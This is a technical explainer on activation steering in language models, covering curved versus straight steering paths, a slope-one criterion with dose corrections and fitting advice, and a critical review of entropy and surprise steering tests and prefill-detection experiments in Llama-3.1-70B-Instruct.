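Straight paths scored about 2.6 to 3 times as high as curved ones in every task, but the absolute differences varied a lot. Dividing a score by 50 gives the average distance per step, which for ages corresponds to an overlap of about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curved one. For weekdays, the overlaps are 0.98 and 0.99, so most outputs on the straight path were close to natural ones. A jump from Monday to Thursday adds little to the score if the outputs before and after it are both natural, so the order of the outputs matters as well as the score.

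The comparison is also flawed because straight-line steering replaced the prompt's whole activation, whereas curved steering replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest. Some of curved steering's advantage may have come from preserving more of the context, and the scores can't show how much.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that the shape of the path matters. They started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the natural sequence. The adjusted path lay closer to the curve through the centroids than the straight one did, scoring 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, where 1 is a perfect match. Both paths stayed within the same 64 components, so a difference in how much of the activation they replaced doesn't explain this result.

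### A smooth curve may not mean smooth values

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth response for weekdays depends on steering late in the model. They steered around the weekday loop at layers 2 and 28 of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. At layer 28, it changed more smoothly. Steering close to the output leaves fewer layers to magnify or suppress differences.

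They also searched web text for activations that naturally fall between the days and found little sign of them. They then tested whether the space between Wednesday and Thursday represents the time of day, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering up to halfway toward a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount in a different direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

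There are only seven weekdays, so this result may not carry over to entropy, which varies continuously. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities to future work. But the weekday case shows that a smooth curve through centroids doesn't guarantee that the points between them represent intermediate values. A researcher can check this by looking for natural activations between neighbouring centroids and finding out what values they have.

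If the output changed in steps, the fitted slope would also depend on where the steering starts and ends. Small changes to the activation that stay within one step would give a slope near 0, even though a larger change would alter the output.

### Steering a belief from 300 toward 500

The clearest example with a continuous quantity comes from Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve.

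They then tried to move the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500. The straight-line method added half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300:

*h*′ = *h* + 0.5(*c*₇₀₀ − *c*₃₀₀)

When steering along the straight path brought the output's mean to 500, its spread was well above the intended 100. Steering along a curve fitted to the centroids kept the spread much closer to 100. Sarfati and colleagues also steered along the difference between two probes' weights, which distorted the output too.

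A researcher who measured only the mean would have counted the straight path as a success. Very different distributions can have the same mean. One split evenly between values around 300 and values around 700 would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be about 224.

The experiment steered activations at the last layer, so it shows how the path of an edit affects the output but can't show whether intermediate layers use a represented mean.

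### Steering bin by bin

Steering toward each bin's centroid is better than stretching one fixed direction, because the displacements can follow the bend in the curve. But it doesn't remove the problem, since the displacements start from the overall mean, and the mean of a curve usually lies off the curve. In the three-centroid example, the mean is (0, 0.67) if the bins are equally full, so the displacement toward the high bin is (1, 0.33). Adding it to a low-value activation at (−1, 1) gives (0, 1.33), which matches the middle centroid in the first coordinate but is far from it in the second.

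One solution is to subtract the centroid of the context's own bin instead of the overall mean:

*h*′ = *h* + *c*ₖ − *c*ₛ

where *s* is the bin the context starts in. The low-value activation now moves from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), exactly on the high centroid. Gupta and colleagues used this formula for weekdays. For entropy, the researcher can find *s* by running the model once without steering. The edit then acts more like setting a value than like shifting it, but it keeps whatever distinguishes this activation from others in its bin.

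Their results on web text suggest that keeping this remainder matters. Activations for the same weekday varied between contexts, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the radius of the loop. Most of this scatter came from each context shifting all seven days together, and subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. Replacing an activation with a centroid would discard the context's contribution, while adding the difference between two centroids preserves it.

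If the activations lie on a curve, a fraction of *f* = 0.5 doesn't lead to the activation for a value halfway between the mean and the target, so it is better to steer toward the centroid of an intermediate bin. With *f* = 1.5, steering toward the most extreme bin can push the activation beyond anything in the data. G. and Lindsey's shifts use both a fraction and the overall mean, so they can have these problems to the extent that their curves bend.

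To measure how much the bend matters, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance along the activations' natural geometry by the straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 means the space is flat. In the three-centroid example, the path through the middle centroid is 2.83 long and the straight path is 2, so the ratio is 1.41. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the advantage of curved over straight steering grew with the curvature. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between personas, found that the two kinds of path nearly coincide where the geometry is locally flat. With many small bins, random errors in the centroids will make the path zigzag and raise the ratio, so it is worth recalculating it with fewer bins.

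Curvature is a particular concern when the output is entropy. In the experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, steering along the straight path widened the model's predictions, and a wider normal distribution has higher entropy. Steering a quantity unrelated to uncertainty could therefore raise output entropy just by moving the activation off its natural curve. This is one reason to compare the result with steering by the same distance in random directions.

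## What slope to expect, and when it should be one

The slope-one criterion comes from a sentence in an appendix by G. and Lindsey, published in May 2026: "A genuinely causal direction would produce a slope close to 1." They plotted the change in output entropy against the entropy of each target bin, with a dashed line of slope 1 for comparison, and found slopes of only 0.011 and 0.035. They don't use the term "slope-one criterion" or derive the expected slope of 1, so the derivation and corrections that follow are a reconstruction.

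A slope of 1 makes sense here because the steered quantity, the entropy of the predicted token, is also the measured output. On ordinary text, each activation's label is the output entropy, so a label 1 nat higher always comes with an output entropy 1 nat higher. Raising the represented value by 1 nat should therefore raise the output entropy by 1 nat if the model gets its output entropy from this representation, and should do nothing if the representation is only a by-product.

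### Deriving the slope

Let *t* be the value of the target bin and *m* the overall mean of the quantity. If the represented value changes in proportion to the distance steered, a steering fraction of *f* changes it by *f*(*t* − *m*). The gain, *g*, is the share of this change that reaches the output, so

change in output = *g* × *f*(*t* − *m*)

Plotted against *t*, this is a straight line with slope *f* × *g* that crosses zero at *t* = *m*. The researcher can check the crossing point as well as the slope. If steering toward the bin nearest the mean value clearly changes the output, then either the centroids lie on a curve that bends away from the overall mean or the steering is disturbing something else.

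Suppose the mean entropy is 0.5 nats and the target bin is at 0.9 nats, a difference of 0.4. The table gives the predicted change in output entropy, with the slope in brackets.

| Steering fraction | Change in represented entropy | Gain of 1 | Gain of 0.3 | Gain of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 nats | 0.2 nats (0.5) | 0.06 nats (0.15) | 0 (0) |
| 1 | 0.4 nats | 0.4 nats (1) | 0.12 nats (0.3) | 0 (0) |
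| 1.5 | 0.6 nats | 0.6 nats (1.5) | 0.18 nats (0.45) | 0 (0) |

The gain is the slope divided by the steering fraction *f*, so a slope of 0.5 means full use if *f* was 0.5, but a gain of only a third if *f* was 1.5. G. and Lindsey used a fraction of 1.5 for entropy, so full use should produce a slope of at least 1.5, and their results fall further short of full use than a comparison with 1 would indicate.

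### When full use gives a slope of 1

For the expected slope to be one, the steering fraction has to be 1. An edit that sets the quantity to a target value meets this condition because it moves the represented value all the way to the target.

The output also has to be the same quantity as the target, in the same units and at the same position. If the targets are in nats but the researcher measures the output in bits, full use gives a slope of 1.44. Steering the entropy of the next prediction should change that prediction's entropy one for one, but there is no reason to expect the same of the prediction after it.

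The slope should be one only if shifts don't add up over layers. In the earlier example of three steered layers, where half of each shift survives to the next layer, a nominal fraction of 1 moves the representation by 1.75 displacements, so full use would give a slope of 1.75. The surviving share may vary from layer to layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, measured how closely the change at later layers aligned with the change at the steered layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The alignment was at least 0.8 at the next layer, gradually fell but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in later layers. These figures describe only the direction of the change, not its length, so they can't be used to calculate the total dose.

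If the horizontal axis shows the change measured after the last steered layer instead of the target value, the slope estimates the gain with no correction for *f* or accumulation.

Finally, the represented value has to change in proportion to the distance moved. Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight-line distances between centroids correlated with distances between the corresponding outputs at 0.89 for weekdays but only 0.36 for ages. Distances along the fitted curves correlated at 0.99 or more in both tasks. For a quantity laid out like age, moving twice as far in a straight line wouldn't reliably change the output by twice as much.

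### Fitting the line

The researcher runs each context once without steering, then steers it toward every bin and subtracts the unsteered output. If every context goes through every bin, the subtraction doesn't alter the fitted slope, but it removes differences between contexts that would otherwise clutter the plot. The slope for one context is

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)Δ / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where Δ is the change in output, *t̄* is the average target value and the sums run over the bins. The overall slope is the average of *b* across contexts.

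The uncertainty should be calculated from the spread of *b* between contexts. Eight contexts and 20 bins give 160 measurements, but the 20 from one context share the same text, so their errors tend to be similar. Treating all 160 as independent can make the interval far too narrow. If four contexts have a slope of 0.1 and four have a slope of 0.5, the average is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.3 ± 2.36 × 0.21/√8, or about 0.12 to 0.48.

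Bootstrapping is an alternative that doesn't assume normally distributed slopes. The researcher repeatedly resamples the contexts with replacement and recalculates the slope each time. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in chat with steering in agent tasks, where the model uses tools. Pinto resampled the test items 10,000 times, keeping each item's chat and agent results together.

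To claim that a model ignores a quantity, a researcher needs the whole interval for the slope to lie within a range too small to matter, and should choose that range before seeing the results. An interval that includes 0 isn't enough, because it may also include large slopes. For example, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested whether steering works better in larger models and found a slope of 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This isn't clear evidence of a trend, but the trend could still be sizeable. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use a threshold of this kind. They count a model as insensitive to a concept if the size of its average slope is no more than a chosen value.

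Unevenly spaced bins can make the slope depend on very few points. With five bins at 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.9 nats, the top bin accounts for 80% of the sum of squares in the formula above. Quantile bins for a confident chat model could easily look like this. Refitting without the top bin shows how much the result depends on it.

The researcher should also plot every bin, because very different curves can have the same slope. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarised steering curves by their slopes only after checking that a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. That check is sensible for a positive result, but it would wrongly reject a true null, because if the output doesn't respond, the only variation is noise, and a line will explain very little of it. The study also required the slope to be positive and statistically significant, so a quantity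 that the model doesn't use would normally fail all three requirements.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) limited steering to the widest range over which the average response moved steadily in one direction. This limit is useful for controlling the model, but in a test of whether the model uses a quantity, it means selecting data by the result, and even noise will sometimes rise steadily over a short range. If the range needs limiting, the researcher can choose it on one set of contexts and measure the slope on another.

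### Curves that one slope describes badly

Entropy can't fall below 0, and this limit alone can lower the slope for a fully used representation. Suppose a context starts at 0.1 nats, the mean is 0.5, and the steering fraction and gain are both 1. For targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 nats, the output should change by −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. But it can fall by only 0.1, so the first two changes are both −0.1 and the fitted slope is 0.65. Fitting only the three highest targets gives the correct slope of 1. This matters for chat models reading their own text, because their entropy is often close to 0 before steering.

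A threshold can also produce the same fitted slope as a steady response. If the output stays the same for the first four targets and then jumps by 0.4 nats at the last, the fitted slope is 0.4, as it would be for a steady response with a gain of 0.4. Without the last target, the slope would be 0.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives reasons to expect curved responses. In its simplified model, steering raises or lowers each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to the strength. The tokens whose logits rise fastest eventually take nearly all the probability, so most tokens become more likely and then less likely as the strength increases. The total probability of all the tokens for the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Tests on eleven language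 models mostly matched these predictions, except in some cases where punctuation dominated at certain strengths.

They also proved that in a real transformer, very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt. The model rescales its activations before the final step, so once the added vector is much larger than everything else, only its direction matters. Increasing the strength further has almost no effect, so a line fitted to that part of the curve would have a slope near 0 even though the steering had completely changed the output.

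Some outputs change in the same direction whichever way the researcher steers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured average surprise on a million tokens of web text and found that it rose with steering in either direction, forming a U around zero strength. A straight line fitted to a symmetrical U has a slope of zero. Output entropy can form an upside-down U. If steering moves the probability of one of two possible tokens from 0.05 to 0.95, entropy rises from 0.20 nats to 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, then falls back to 0.20.

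Pinto found a case where a drop in the effect at high steering strength changed the conclusion. When one model worked as an agent, the steering effect reached 0.995 on a scale up to 1 at strength 30, then fell to about 0 at strength 43, after the output had become incoherent. An S-shaped curve fitted to all the points implied that the agent needed 20 more units of steering than the chat model to reach half its full response, but reading the halfway points directly from the data implied that it needed about 4 fewer.

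Measuring at a single strength can also mislead. Pinto divided the steering effect in agent tasks by the effect in chat for five combinations of model and behaviour. In all five, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so a researcher who tested one strength could have concluded that agent tasks weaken steering or that they increase its effect, depending on the strength chosen.

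### Reading the result

If the model fully uses the quantity, the gain should be near 1 once the researcher has corrected the slope for the dose, provided the curve is reasonably straight. But a gain near 1, even with a narrow interval, doesn't prove full use, because the displacement may also shift a correlated quantity that the model uses instead.

A gain near 0 suggests that later layers don't use the representation at the steered location, provided that the edit was large enough. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports an edit that was too small. A strength that worked on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 0.02 times the natural difference between medical categories in Gemma-3-4B-it, whose activations are much larger. Steering Gemma at this strength changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction. Steering at 0.55 times the natural difference changed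 118. Even if later layers fully used the representation, a steering fraction of 0.02 would give a slope of only 0.02.

The shift may also fade before the model can use it. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy a story was from 0 to 10, and trained probes to predict the rating from activations as the model read the story. Steering with a probe's weights at one layer changed the readout there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the rating didn't move. When they steered a run of eight layers, the change lasted to the output. The measured gain is therefore the share of the shift that survives multiplied by the share of the surviving shift that the model uses. Steering at one layer did work with a difference of means, so the fading was partly due to the choice of direction.

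A slope between 0 and 1 might mean that the model uses this representation together with others. If the output is the average of two copies of the quantity, steering one copy gives a slope of 0.5, even though both copies are equally causal. So a slope well below 1 isn't evidence that a direction has no causal role. An average slope of 0.5 might also come from contexts with very different slopes. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues fitted slopes in logits per unit of steering strength for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. The slopes varied widely within datasets, and in several datasets, steering moved the answer the wrong way for almost half the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors.

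Such variation may arise because steering adds the same vector to every context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in roughly the same direction as their average. When the differences vary more in direction, the average vector poorly matches many contexts. Plotting the slope for each context would show whether a moderate average comes from consistent partial use or from a mixture of high and low slopes.

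A gain above 1 is usually a reason to recheck the dose, since shifts may have added up over layers. Later layers might also amplify the quantity, or the edit might raise entropy by pushing the activation away from values the model normally produces. If so, steering toward low-entropy bins would probably raise output entropy too, and the plot would be U-shaped.

A negative slope means the output moves in the opposite direction to the represented quantity. The direction may carry a correlated quantity with the opposite effect, or later layers may overcorrect for the change. The model might also use the quantity to counteract it, as a thermostat turns the heating down when the temperature rises. A consistently negative slope is evidence that the output responds to the edit, but it contradicts the hypothesis that the model copies the represented value to its output.

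### When the quantity and the output differ

Often there is no reason to expect a slope of 1. For example, a model's surprise at the token it has just read may affect its uncertainty about the next one, but an extra nat of surprise needn't add a nat of entropy. The researcher then needs another benchmark, and the natural choice is how much the output changes when the input, rather than steering, changes the quantity.

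G. and Lindsey took this approach with surprise. They held a context fixed, added one token chosen from 20 positions in the model's own ranking, and measured the entropy of the prediction that followed. They did this with an instruction-tuned model in chats and on web text, and with the base model on web text. The results roughly fitted the equation

(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

where *H* is the entropy before the new token, *S* is the token's surprise, and *H*′ is the entropy afterwards. Rearranging gives

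*H*′ ≈ *aS* + (1 − *a* + *β*)*H*

Within one context *H* is constant, so each extra nat of surprise changes the next entropy by *a* nats, and *a* is the natural slope. The natural slope was similar in all three settings, while *β*, which only moves the line up or down, was strongly negative in chats and near 0 elsewhere. G. and Lindsey reasoned that if the surprise representation causes this response, steering the representation should reproduce it.

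They don't turn this into a general rule, but it extends easily to other quantities:

gain = (steering slope / *f*) / natural slope

If the natural slope is 0.4, steering with a fraction of 0.5 should give a slope of 0.2. A measured slope of 0.1 would be half the expected slope, a gain of 0.5. The slope-one criterion is the special case where the natural slope is 1, which is true by definition when the quantity is the output entropy itself.

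The natural slope depends on how the researcher varies the input. Cyberey and colleagues tested whether language models treat loan applicants differently by gender, using 1,000 applicant profiles. They moved each activation to a neutral point on a gender direction, steered it from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, and fitted a line to the probability of a "bad credit" prediction. They also changed the profiles themselves, by either stating the applicant's gender or adding a first name. The scores below are in percentage points, and a negative score means the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women than for men.

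| Model | Steering slope | Stated gender | Names given almost only to girls or boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

Steering Llama had about seven times the natural effect when that effect was measured by stating the gender, but the two effects were similar when names were used instead. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that stating the gender missed a bias that both steering and names revealed, and the results for Llama and Fin-Llama3 support this.

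However, these scores can't be compared directly as measures of gain, because their units differ. The steering score is the change per unit of strength, and the range from −1 to 1 covers two units, while the other scores are differences between women and men. A fair comparison would measure how far each change to the profile moves the activation along the gender direction, then plot the output against that movement for both natural and steered cases. Cyberey and colleagues measured each name's position along the direction, which correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among babies given that name. But they measured it in a separate prompt about the name's gender, so it may not match the name's effect within a loan profile.

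Changing the input also tends to change more than one quantity. Cyberey and colleagues calculated the share of variation in each model's predictions that came from factors such as credit history and savings. Adding names changed these shares by up to 0.07, while steering changed them by no more than 0.01. A name may suggest age or ethnicity as well as gender. Similarly, replacing a likely token with an unlikely one increases surprise, but it also changes what the sentence is about, which can itself affect the next entropy. Averaging over many names or tokens helps only if these other effects aren't correlated with the quantity.

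Even with well-chosen inputs, the natural slope includes every route by which the quantity affects the output, while steering tests only the routes that pass through the edited activation. A gain of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the natural effect bypasses that activation. If a route that bypasses it works in the opposite direction, the natural slope will be smaller than the effect of the steered routes alone, and the gain can exceed 1 even when the dose is correct.

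## The first slope-one test: output entropy and input surprise

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a median output entropy of 0.02 nats when it reads its own chat replies and 1.74 nats when it reads web text. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. At 0.02 nats, one token has almost all the probability.

Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also compared texts from different sources that answered the same 20 open-ended questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Across several model families and sizes, models had 3 to 4 times lower entropy on their own answers than on text from other sources. A model's predictions therefore depend on whether it wrote the preceding text, or at least on something correlated with that.

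One possible explanation is that the model keeps an internal estimate of its uncertainty and uses it to set how widely it spreads its predictions. Another is that it tracks how surprising recent tokens were and becomes more confident when they were unsurprising. G. and Lindsey found representations of both quantities and steered each one.

### Eight quantities and three sets of centroids

They looked for eight features. Four appeared in the earlier "Paris" example: the entropy of the predicted token, the entropy and surprise of the incoming token, and excess surprise. The table describes the other four for the same activation, at "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris".

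| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the next prediction | How uncertain the model will be one token after its current prediction |
| Surprise of the previous token | How unlikely "is" was |
| Running averages of entropy and of surprise | Recent or upcoming values, with nearer tokens counting more |

They computed centroids for each feature in three settings: the base model (the version before chat training) reading web text, the chat model reading the same text, and the chat model reading its own replies. In every setting, each feature's centroids formed an ordered curve.

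G. and Lindsey compared these curves using two measures. The cosine between matching centroids shows whether the same value lies in the same direction from the mean. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation and measures whether the centroids are arranged the same way relative to one another. The figures below are for layer 21 and come from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives different similarity figures.

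| Comparison with the base model on web text | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model on web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven features, 0.07 for incoming entropy | Low only for incoming entropy (0.19) |
| Chat model on its own replies | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight features | At least 0.79 for six features, 0.16 for incoming entropy, 0.23 for previous surprise |

Chat training left the web-text directions mostly unchanged. On the model's own replies, most of the curves kept their shape but pointed in new directions. Both the model and the text differ in the second row, so it can't show which of them matters. But G. and Lindsey found the same pattern when they compared the chat model's two sets of centroids. This means the source of the text changes the directions even within one model.

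### Steering the entropy representation

The entropy test used the entropy of the predicted token, with centroids from the chat model's own replies. The 20 bins ran from 0 to 0.93 nats. They steered toward each bin with a fraction of 1.5 at layers 4 to 20 of the model's 80, using eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text, all fixed in advance. They measured the output entropy at one position in each.

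Over the whole range of bins, output entropy moved by 0.04 nats in the chats and 0.06 nats on web text. The fitted slopes were 0.011 and 0.035. Over the 0.93-nat range, a steady rise at those slopes would account for only about 0.01 and 0.03 nats, so much of the movement was scatter or curvature.

Dividing the slopes by the steering fraction of 1.5 gives gains of 0.007 and 0.023. These gains would be even smaller if shifts added up over the 17 steered layers.

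| How much of each shift survives a layer | Total shift, in centroid displacements | Gain in chats | Gain on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| Half | About 3 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| All | 25.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |

An error in the dose is therefore unlikely to hide a large effect. The gain in chats would be 0.5 only if the effective shift were 0.022 displacements, about a seventieth of the nominal fraction.

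The lower limit on entropy can't explain the result either, because nothing prevented entropy from rising. Even if the overall mean were as high as 0.4 nats, steering toward the top bin should have raised entropy by about 0.8 nats if the model fully used the representation.

The null result is convincing for these directions at these layers. G. and Lindsey similarly conclude only that output entropy doesn't substantially depend on the entropy representation they identified. The appendix heading, "On-policy entropy representations are not causal", is broader, and three features of the test make it too strong.

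First, the steering stopped at layer 20. In the chat model's own replies, the shape of the centroid curves changes fairly sharply around that layer and then stays stable over a narrower range. The later layers may represent entropy in a different form, which this test didn't steer.

The web-text result is also weak evidence about how the model represents entropy on web text. G. and Lindsey steered those passages with centroids from chat replies, although the chat model's representations of web text lie in other directions. The slope of 0.035 shows that the chat directions don't control entropy on web text, but it doesn't rule out that the web-text directions do.

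Finally, the test measured the output but not the represented entropy after layer 20. If the shifts at different layers partly cancelled, or if later layers restored the original value, the output might not change even if the model normally used the representation.

The model might not need this representation, because its next-token probabilities have some entropy whether or not an earlier layer has estimated it. The early layers might encode how predictable a context is, which would let a researcher decode the output entropy from them, while the model computes the probabilities from other information.

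### Changing the surprise of a real token

Before steering surprise, G. and Lindsey checked whether surprising tokens change output entropy. This token-substitution experiment, which supplied the natural slope in the previous section, used 20 chat prompts and 50 web passages. In one chat example, they measured the entropy of the prediction after the most likely next word, "were", after "lived", and after the less likely "built".

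In the fitted equation, *β* is the proportional change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. For instance, a *β* of −0.3 would mean that entropy fell by 30%. On web text *β* was near 0, so entropy changed only when a token was more or less surprising than expected. It was strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected.

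That difference could help explain why the model is so confident in chats. But G. and Lindsey measured every chat context at the end of the prompt, where the added token was the first of the reply. The first word of a reply may settle more of what follows than a word in the middle of a passage does. So the negative *β* might partly reflect the start of a reply rather than the chat format.

The equation also fits the results when the base model continues web text at different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, so excess surprise averages zero. With *β* near 0, entropy should then stay roughly level, and it did. At lower temperatures, the model picks likely tokens more often, so surprise is lower than expected on average, and entropy fell as the text went on.

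This suggests a feedback loop in which unsurprising tokens reduce entropy, which makes the next token less surprising. G. and Lindsey propose that chat training may start such a loop by making the model more confident on text in the assistant's format, but they haven't tested this. The temperature experiment changes the text's content as well as its surprise, so it can't show whether the model uses an internal representation of surprise.

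### Steering the surprise representation

They tested that by steering toward the centroids for the incoming token's surprise at layers 0 to 39, with a fraction of 0.5. They sorted the contexts into groups of ten by pre-steering entropy. Steering toward low-surprise bins lowered output entropy, and steering toward high-surprise bins raised it. Over a range of bins similar to that in the entropy test, output entropy moved by roughly the size of the bin.

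The fall in entropy is more informative than the rise, because a general disturbance to the activations would probably raise entropy whichever direction the model was steered. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, describes adding vectors for unrelated concepts to 14 open models. These vectors tended to shrink the gap between the models' scores for "yes" and "no", even on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. A similar effect could account for some of the rise in entropy when G. and Lindsey steered toward high surprise. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the rise this effect explains.

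Centroids from the base model produced the same pattern as centroids from the chat model's own replies. This is reassuring but slightly odd, because the cosines between the two sets in the appendix were negative for every feature at layer 21. If the two sets pointed in exactly opposite directions, steering toward high surprise with one would lower surprise according to the other. But the cosines are fairly small, so most of each displacement is orthogonal to the other. Later layers may respond to both, or the effect may depend on layers where the two sets agree better.

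It is also unclear which quantity caused the effect, because the surprise centroids probably carry some of the incoming token's entropy too. Repeating the test with centroids for excess surprise would help separate the two.

### Comparing the two tests

G. and Lindsey present the surprise result as a contrast to the entropy result, but the tests differed in almost every setting.

| | Entropy test | Surprise test |
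|---|---|---|
| Quantity steered | Entropy of the predicted token | Surprise of the incoming token |
| Source of centroids | The chat model's own replies | The same, and the base model on web text |
| Steering fraction | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Layers | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
| Contexts | 8 chats and 8 web passages | 10 at each level of starting entropy |
| Change in output entropy | 0.04 and 0.06 nats | Roughly the size of the bin |
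| Reported slope | 0.011 and 0.035 | None |

The difference in steering fraction doesn't explain the contrast, because the test with the larger fraction had the smaller effect. Equal fractions might not shift the activations equally, though, because the surprise centroids may lie farther from the mean than the entropy centroids.

The choice of layers is a more serious problem. The surprise test covered 23 layers that the entropy test left out, including 19 after layer 20, where the curves for the model's own text change shape. Perhaps entropy steering would also work if it continued to layer 39. Steering both quantities over the same layers, on the same contexts and with shifts of the same length, would settle this and take fairly little compute.

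The benchmark also differs between the quantities. For surprise, it is the natural slope, *a*, rather than 1. With a fraction of 0.5, the steering slope should be 0.5*a* if the model fully uses the surprise representation and shifts don't accumulate. A response about the size of the bin means a slope near 1. That would match the natural effect only if *a* were about 2, so that each extra nat of surprise added 2 nats of entropy.

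If *a* is smaller than that, the shifts probably added up over the 40 layers, or steering affected something besides surprise. For example, if half of each shift carried over to the next layer, the total would be about one full displacement, and an *a* of 1 would be enough. So the experiment is good evidence that changes along the surprise directions affect output entropy, but it doesn't establish that steering reproduces the size of the natural effect.

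In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, pushing layers 4 to 20 toward the chat entropy centroids hardly changes output entropy, while pushing layers 0 to 39 toward the surprise centroids changes it a lot. Surprise is therefore a plausible partial cause of the model's confidence on its own text, but these data don't establish the broader claim that the model uses surprise and ignores entropy. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the surprise representation affects output entropy, or what else does.

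### Noticing a prefill

The same paper studies another way a model might recognise its own text. Researchers can prefill a reply by writing its opening words and letting the model continue. The model may react to the prefill in its predictions, and may also be able to report the prefill when asked. G. and Lindsey found that these two abilities use different information.

They first showed that the chat model tends to choose a topic before it starts to answer. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The chat model returned to the same topic much more often than the base model. When they prefilled an opening about a specific topic, such as "Haggis is", the chat model's entropy over the following text was higher after the open prompt than after a prompt about haggis. In the base model, entropy was lower after the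 open prompt, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a topic that was still undecided.

They then asked the chat model to answer a question and report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. To find out what the report depended on, they replaced the keys and values for the user's message in the model's attention cache with those from a different prompt. Keys and values are numbers stored for each token, which the model uses to retrieve information about that token when it processes later ones.

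In five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model initially gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Swapping in the keys and values from a prompt that matched the prefill lowered this to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight domains, the reverse edit made the model report a prefill that wasn't there, for at least one choice of when to start the edit. The edit worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a stored intention only when it needs to report on the answer.

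This agrees with Lindsey's earlier paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models tell intended outputs from unintended ones by checking their earlier intentions against the text they have produced.

G. and Lindsey next tested whether this comparison uses the model's representations of entropy or surprise. At each layer, they calculated how the edit changed the output of attention and split that change into a part within the space spanned by all their entropy and surprise centroids and a part perpendicular to it. Adding only the part within that space did not change the verdict, while adding only the perpendicular part reproduced the edit's full effect.

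The success of the second part isn't surprising. The centroids span at most several hundred of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so most changes to the activation would lie largely outside that space. The failure of the first part is more informative because it shows that the entropy and surprise components of this edit weren't enough to change the verdict, though a larger change in either might have an effect.

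Behavioural evidence from other models also suggests that noticing a prefill and reacting to it are partly separate. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued for or against a model's usual preferences on trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbusters. They recorded whether the model identified the text as foreign when asked, and whether it returned to its usual preference. Across eight models, three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08. In Claude Opus 4.5, one occurred without the other in 32% to 40% of trials. These results fit the separation that G. and Lindsey found, but they can't confirm its mechanism because Wang and colleagues measured answers rather than entropy and didn't look inside the models.

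### Later and related experiments

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the two steering tests, on the same model or another. The closest follow-up is *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), by one of the original researchers. It uses data from the same project to test how entropy steering affects a different output: whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claims to have written a short summary.

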